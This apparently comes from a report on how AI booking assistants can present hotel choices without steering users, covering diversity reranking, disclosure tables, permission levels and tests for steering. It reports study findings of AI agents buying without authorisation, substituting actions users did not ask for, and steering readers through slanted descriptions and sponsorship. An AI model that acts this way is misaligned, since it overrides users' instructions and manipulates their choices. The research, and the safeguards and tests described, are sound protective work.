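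The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the alternative, and the number would be hard to interpret anyway. If 3% of users had switched, most of the others might like the personalised feed, or might never have opened the menu. Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donor experiment showed that people often stay with a default they would not have chosen. A platform could separate preference from habit by asking a random group of users to pick a feed, with neither option preselected, and asking them again a month later.

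The French regulator's opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), lists the Digital Services Act among the laws that may apply to AI agents. It is not obvious what an agent should do without profiling. It could ignore past chats and work only from the current request. That would suit the Lisbon traveller well enough, since she can say that she wants a quiet street for under €150, but a vaguer request would give the agent little information. Matz and colleagues' generic agent fell back on popular titles, so if people had a right to an agent without a profile, many of those who used it could be sent to the same famous hotels.

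## How an assistant can present options without steering

The research so far suggests six steps an assistant can take to help the Lisbon traveller without steering her, even if it works only from her request. Some of the advice has direct support from an experiment or audit that tested much the same thing. The rest is inferred, usually by applying findings about films, books or simulated purchases to real hotels.

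| Step | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to speak | People differ in how much unrequested help they want | Ask a question only if the answer would change the shortlist |
| Build the shortlist | People found varied lists of films easier to choose from | The same is true of three hotels |
| Describe the options | Asking AI models for a neutral table nearly ended their sponsored recommendations | Parallel descriptions also protect people's own choices |
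| Recommend or hold back | An AI's recommendation moves people's choices | Keeping it apart from the list weakens its pull |
| Leave a way to browse | People rated film lists more highly after adjusting them | A way past the shortlist protects people from a biased one |
| Act within permission | Written conditions reduced unauthorised purchases in simulations | Precise limits will protect real bookings |

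### Deciding whether to speak

The traveller has asked for help, so the assistant should answer, though it may need to ask her a question first. If she hasn't said whether she prefers the old town or the riverside, one short question is worthwhile, as long as she knows the answer. If she has never been to Lisbon, she may find out what she likes only by looking, so the assistant should show her a hotel in each area.

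The assistant needs a better reason to send her messages she didn't ask for. Suppose she has booked a room for three nights at €138 a night with free cancellation, and a similar one nearby drops to €110. By Horvitz's rule, a small notification makes sense even if she will probably ignore it, because it does little harm and could save her €84. That calculation has to count the benefit to her, not a commission for the assistant's maker.

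### Building a varied shortlist

Suppose 40 of the 600 hotels have a room under €150 on her dates and some evidence of a quiet street. The assistant scores each one from 0 to 1 for how well it fits her request. If it shows her the top three, they may be nearly identical hotels on the same lane.

A standard remedy is maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. The software picks the best match, then repeatedly adds the option with the highest value of

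λ × *relevance* − (1 − λ) × *similarity*

where *similarity* is the option's greatest similarity to anything already on the list. With λ at 1, this is an ordinary ranking by relevance. With λ at 0, only difference counts. (The scale runs the opposite way from Steck's calibration formula, in which a higher λ gave more weight to balance.)

Suppose hotel A is already on the list. Hotel B, two doors away, has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Hotel C, by the river, has a relevance of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.20.

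| | Hotel B | Hotel C | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | C |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.792 − 0.095 = 0.697 | 0.63 − 0.02 = 0.61 | B |

The two hotels tie when λ is about 0.81. For third place, we also consider hotel D, which is in a residential district and has a relevance of 0.60. D's similarity is 0.35 to both A and B, and 0.25 to C. The similarity between B and C is 0.20. With λ at 0.5, the list is A, C, D. At 0.7, it is A, C, B, because B's higher relevance outweighs its similarity to A. At 0.9, it is A, B, C.

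λ has no correct setting. *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (2024) warns that the effect of changing it can be hard to predict. *Paper Circle* (2026), a tool for finding research papers, offers three modes, with λ at 0.8, 0.65 or 0.5. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting at about 0.3 to see what is available, then narrowing the query and raising λ to about 0.7. In their pilot study, four out of five students chose the varied ranking over the ordinary one for a search task, but such a small sample is very little evidence.

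A low λ would suit someone new to Lisbon, but it can include poor matches. At λ = 0.3, a hotel with a relevance of only 0.30 and a similarity of 0.05 to the others would rank third, ahead of D. The assistant should therefore apply the traveller's limits first, so that no hotel is included just because it is different.

The result also depends on what counts as similar. Software that compares descriptions might treat a hotel with a pool and a hotel with a bar as very different, even if both face the same noisy avenue. For this traveller, area, price and cancellation terms matter more. A designer could also steer users by defining similarity so that a sponsor's rivals count as near-duplicates of one another and only one of them reaches the list.

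Above the list, the assistant should state its criteria in a sentence or two. For a hotel search, it might say that it compared 600 hotels, kept the 40 that met the user's limits, and chose three good matches in different areas. It should also name any large booking site it couldn't search. The user can then object to a criterion. Similar explanations helped users in the TasteWeights experiment, but the experiment did not test whether they made people harder to steer.

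### Describing every hotel in the same terms

Salvi and colleagues' models steered readers partly by describing rival books flatly or attaching caveats only to them. The simplest protection is to give every hotel the same lines, including one for its main drawback:

| | Hotel A | Hotel C | Hotel D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per night, with tax | €138 | €121 | €146 |
| Area | Old town | Riverside | Residential |
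| Guests who complain of street noise | 3 of 60 | 8 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Free cancellation | Until 2 days before | None | Until 7 days before |
| Main drawback | No lift | Long walk to the centre | Few reviews |
| Commission to the assistant's maker | None | 10% | None |

C and D have the same rate of complaints, but ten reviews are much weaker evidence than 80. The assistant should word the rates the same way for every hotel. Otherwise, it could truthfully write that 90% of C's guests had no complaint about noise and that 5% of A's guests complained, which would make the noisier hotel sound better. If it lacks a fact, it should write "unknown" instead of dropping the line.

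The direct evidence for such tables comes from Maier and colleagues' flight test, which measured what models recommended, not what people booked. The assistant decides which lines to include, so the traveller should be able to add one, such as whether the bedrooms face the street.

### Keeping the recommendation apart

In a study by Choi and colleagues, employees moved their pension plans a good part of the way towards whatever an AI recommended. If the aim is for the traveller to compare the hotels, the assistant should therefore show the comparison first and put any recommendation below it, or wait until she asks for one. If she asks which hotel to take, it should answer, because refusing would give her less help than she wanted.

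A conditional recommendation leaves the trade-off to the traveller. The assistant might suggest hotel A if quiet matters most to her, and hotel C if she would rather be by the river and save €17 a night. If it suggests C, it should mention the commission and the lack of free cancellation again, since she may have skipped those lines. It should say when two hotels are nearly tied. It should ask which hotel she wants instead of offering to book its favourite, because that offer would act as a default.

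Keeping the recommendation separate from the list of options is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers could test it by choosing the recommended hotel at random and placing the recommendation inside the list for half of users and below it for the rest. If separation works, users who see the recommendation below the list will pick that hotel less often.

### A way past the three hotels

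Below the table, the assistant can offer critiques like those in Burke's wine catalogue, such as "quieter", "cheaper" or "nearer the river". If the traveller picks "nearer the river", the assistant can search that area with a higher λ, since she now wants good matches more than variety. It should also link to all 40 hotels in a list she can sort, and to the other 560 with the reason it rejected each one.

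After each change, she should see which hotels moved. If she taps "quieter", the new hotels should have fewer noise complaints, and the table should make that easy to check. Otherwise the button might be no better than Vaccaro and colleagues' random controls. Most people will probably never open the full list, so it does little for them directly, but a journalist or regulator can use it to check whether the top three hotels belonged there.

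### Acting within the permission given

Once the traveller has chosen, the assistant may be able to book for her. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role that the user keeps. Their running example is a research report, but the levels fit a hotel booking too:

| Level | Traveller's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She runs the search, and the agent helps when she wants it |
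| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can edit the list or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks for her preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a hotel and needs her only to approve payment or solve a problem |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still work at level 3. The level can also change during a task. The traveller might act as a consultant while the agent searches, pick one of the three hotels, and let the agent pay without asking again if the terms haven't changed.

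She could allow the agent to book the hotel she picked for those dates by Friday, provided it costs at most €450 in total and has free cancellation. The agent needs her approval for anything else. If she picks C, which has no free cancellation, the agent has to point that out and ask before booking.

For *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play shoppers and judge what an agent was allowed to do in 270 clothing and hotel cases. Even when the item suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal and a refund was available, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. They allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50%) than for clothes (25%).

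The researchers then gave such cases to 16 AI models. The models almost never bought anything above a stated price ceiling but were less consistent about other risks. They held back from booking a non-refundable room 81% of the time under the most cautious instructions and only 10% of the time under the most permissive. The traveller should therefore make free cancellation an explicit condition, like the price.

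Writing conditions down helps but isn't enough. Shimizu and colleagues found that when a person had not authorised a purchase, models bought the item anyway 39% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. Giving the models short cards with each person's conditions, such as confirming before a final sale, lowered the range to 11% to 48%. Ordinary software should therefore enforce whatever limits it can, for example with a payment card that declines anything over €450.

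The same study found that 30 to 40 of a person's judgements were enough to predict her others with a typical accuracy of 79%, even though people disagreed a lot. But someone who books two hotels a year would need at least 15 years to supply that many. The researchers tested only one person's judgements across both clothes and hotels, and her judgements about clothes were a poor guide to those about hotels. Asking the traveller for her limits is more practical.

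Asking a user to approve each risky step is less safe than it sounds, because people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

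The 35 people in that group faced 245 unwanted actions in total. Of these, 148 went through, 133 of them after the person approved. People who had no rules and reviewed every action blocked a larger share, by about 20 percentage points. The designs differed in several ways, so the rules themselves may not explain the gap. Still, choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, and many people then approve the action.

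Fatigue is probably one reason users approve what an assistant proposes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness instead of preference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that agents proceed with routine work within declared limits and pause when human judgement would affect the outcome.

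For example, the assistant could tell the traveller in a single prompt that hotel A now costs €156 a night, €6 over her limit, and that she can cancel free until two days before. She should be able to change the dates or the room as well as answer yes or no. Current products may not allow such precise permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

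An agent can also exceed its permission by doing something slightly different from what the user asked. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people ask an assistant for a letter cancelling an investment they had earlier supported. For 60 of them, the scripted assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 (75%) sent it. Eleven of those 45 said they still wanted to cancel, though some of the others may have come to prefer a suspension.

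If the traveller has always asked for quiet hotels and now picks one on a lively street, the assistant may mention the noise once. It should then book the hotel she picked. Yang calls this standard "faithful enactment", meaning that the completed action must match the instruction, even if a substitute looks sensible.

### Is any list neutral?

One could object that these steps only replace one kind of steering with another. Some hotel has to come first, and a table with a line about noise draws attention away from breakfast. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally in Verfassungsblog's *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that nudges and other ways of arranging choices are inevitable, so it is pointless to wish them away. In a book chapter, he accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges, though not to nudging in general.

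No list is neutral, but that doesn't make every list acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car, on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to list some hotel first, but it doesn't have to sell the top spot.

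In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue that people who influence others on purpose have responsibilities that people who do so by accident don't. They also reject the defence that nudged people remain free to choose otherwise, because designers use nudges exactly where people tend not to exercise that freedom.

Suppose three hotels are equally good, and whichever comes first gets 40% of bookings while the others get 30% each. If the assistant shuffles the order for each traveller, every hotel gets a third of the bookings. Position still affects individual travellers, but it favours no hotel. If a hotel buys first place, it gets 40% every time. If the assistant sorts by noise complaints at the traveller's request, the quietest hotel gets the 40%, so the order still favours one hotel, but for a reason the traveller chose.

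An assistant can therefore aim for influence that users can see, can contest and would endorse given their own goals. Each condition is weak by itself. Labels did little for the readers Salvi and colleagues studied, and the ability to object is of little use without information. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to understand the situation and the authority to act. A traveller who can reorder three hotels but cannot learn about the others lacks the knowledge.

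Even sound reasoning can serve someone else's purpose. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, worries that designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. For example, an assistant might deliberately choose three hotels owned by the same chain, then describe them accurately and let the traveller weigh them carefully.

Piumsomboon (2026) takes much the same view of neutrality in *Self++*, a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality. In this view, choosing what to make visible is already a value judgement, so the framework requires that users can inspect and revise such choices. It is still an inference that this would reduce steering in practice. Testing it would take an experiment that combined disclosure, real controls and a fair shortlist, and compared people's choices with those they made from an ordinary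 list.

### When the traveller wants to save effort

The traveller may also have turned to an assistant to avoid reading tables, and for many purchases she shouldn't have to. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), all at Spotify, propose delegating when people can state their preferences in advance, software can check the result, and mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon doesn't. For tasks in between, the agent should prepare a shortlist and let the person choose.

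That is a position paper with no experiment to test the rule, but simple arithmetic also supports it. Suppose, as before, that there is a 70% chance she wants the old town and a 30% chance she wants the riverside, and that a hotel in the wrong area is worth nothing to her. The best hotel the assistant can find in each area is worth 0.99 if she wants that area, and the effort of reading a listing or answering a question subtracts 0.02.

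| What the assistant does | Average value, less her effort |
|---|---|
| Books the best old-town hotel | 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.69 |
| Shows her the best hotel in each area | 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 |
| Asks which area she wants, then books | 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 |
| Already knows the area and books | 0.99 |

When a traveller first visits a place, choosing a hotel is well worth a minute of her attention. Asking her again once the assistant knows which hotel she prefers wastes her time. If she returns next spring and wants the same hotel, the assistant can book it within the same limits on price and cancellation. It should check with her first if something relevant has changed, such as a new building site next door.

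Routine delegation works less well when a user wants variety. The agents that Matz and colleagues tested chose less varied titles when they picked one at a time, so someone who has an assistant choose a film every evening may need to ask for an occasional surprise. Variety matters less when the user is rebooking a hotel they liked.

### Four tests for steering

Following these steps doesn't guarantee a fair result, and user satisfaction is poor evidence of fairness. Four tests can detect steering, and researchers have used versions of them. Each test needs many runs because the assistant's answers vary.

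The simplest test for order effects is to reverse the options and see whether the recommendation changes. Reversing a list of three hotels leaves the middle one in place, so a tester should also rotate the list until each hotel has appeared in every position. If order has no effect, the recommended hotel will be listed first in a third of the trials. A traveller can try a rough version by pasting the same three hotels into two new chats in opposite orders.

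To measure the effect of sponsorship, a tester can keep the hotels and facts the same and run three versions, in which hotel A pays, hotel C pays or nobody pays. If the assistant recommends A in 70 of 100 conversations when A pays and in 40 when C pays, sponsorship explains the 30-point gap. Comparing both results with the unsponsored version shows how much of the gap comes from promoting A when it pays and how much from playing it down when C pays.

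A tester should also record which hotels the assistant shortlists and whether it gives each one's price and drawbacks. This would catch steering by omission, which Salvi and colleagues did not test in their experiment.

A tester can check whether an assistant steers people by comparing their choices with a chance baseline. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which an agent shows people five New York hotels and promotes one. If the tester selects the promoted hotel at random and the promotion has no effect, about 20% of people will choose it. Among 400 people, that is about 80, and chance variation will usually keep the number between 64 and 96. If 130 people chose it, the agent would clearly have influenced them. The comparison fails if the agent always promotes the same hotel, because that hotel might simply be the best.

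The last test is to tell people which hotel the assistant promoted and how, then let them choose again at no charge. Some people change their minds anyway, so the test needs a second group that chose from a neutral list. Salvi and colleagues could compare their chat users with people who had only searched. A small change doesn't rule out steering, since people may stick with a choice because they have already made it. With a real booking, the disclosure has to come before free cancellation ends.

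An agent that passes a steering test on one page may fail on another. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that more reasoning made agents much less likely to follow a default but more open to social influence. Such an agent might ignore the order of a list but still follow a badge reading "Most booked by couples". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that agents are more susceptible than people to page designs meant for people. Testers should therefore vary badges, defaults and reasoning settings as well as order and sponsors.

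The user's approval needs testing too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes habituation testing, in which reviewers occasionally receive a proposal with a deliberate mistake, and the system blocks the action before it can do harm. The traveller, for example, might be shown a booking for the right hotel but in June instead of May. If she approves it, her approval offers little protection, and the agent in practice has a higher level of autonomy than its settings show.
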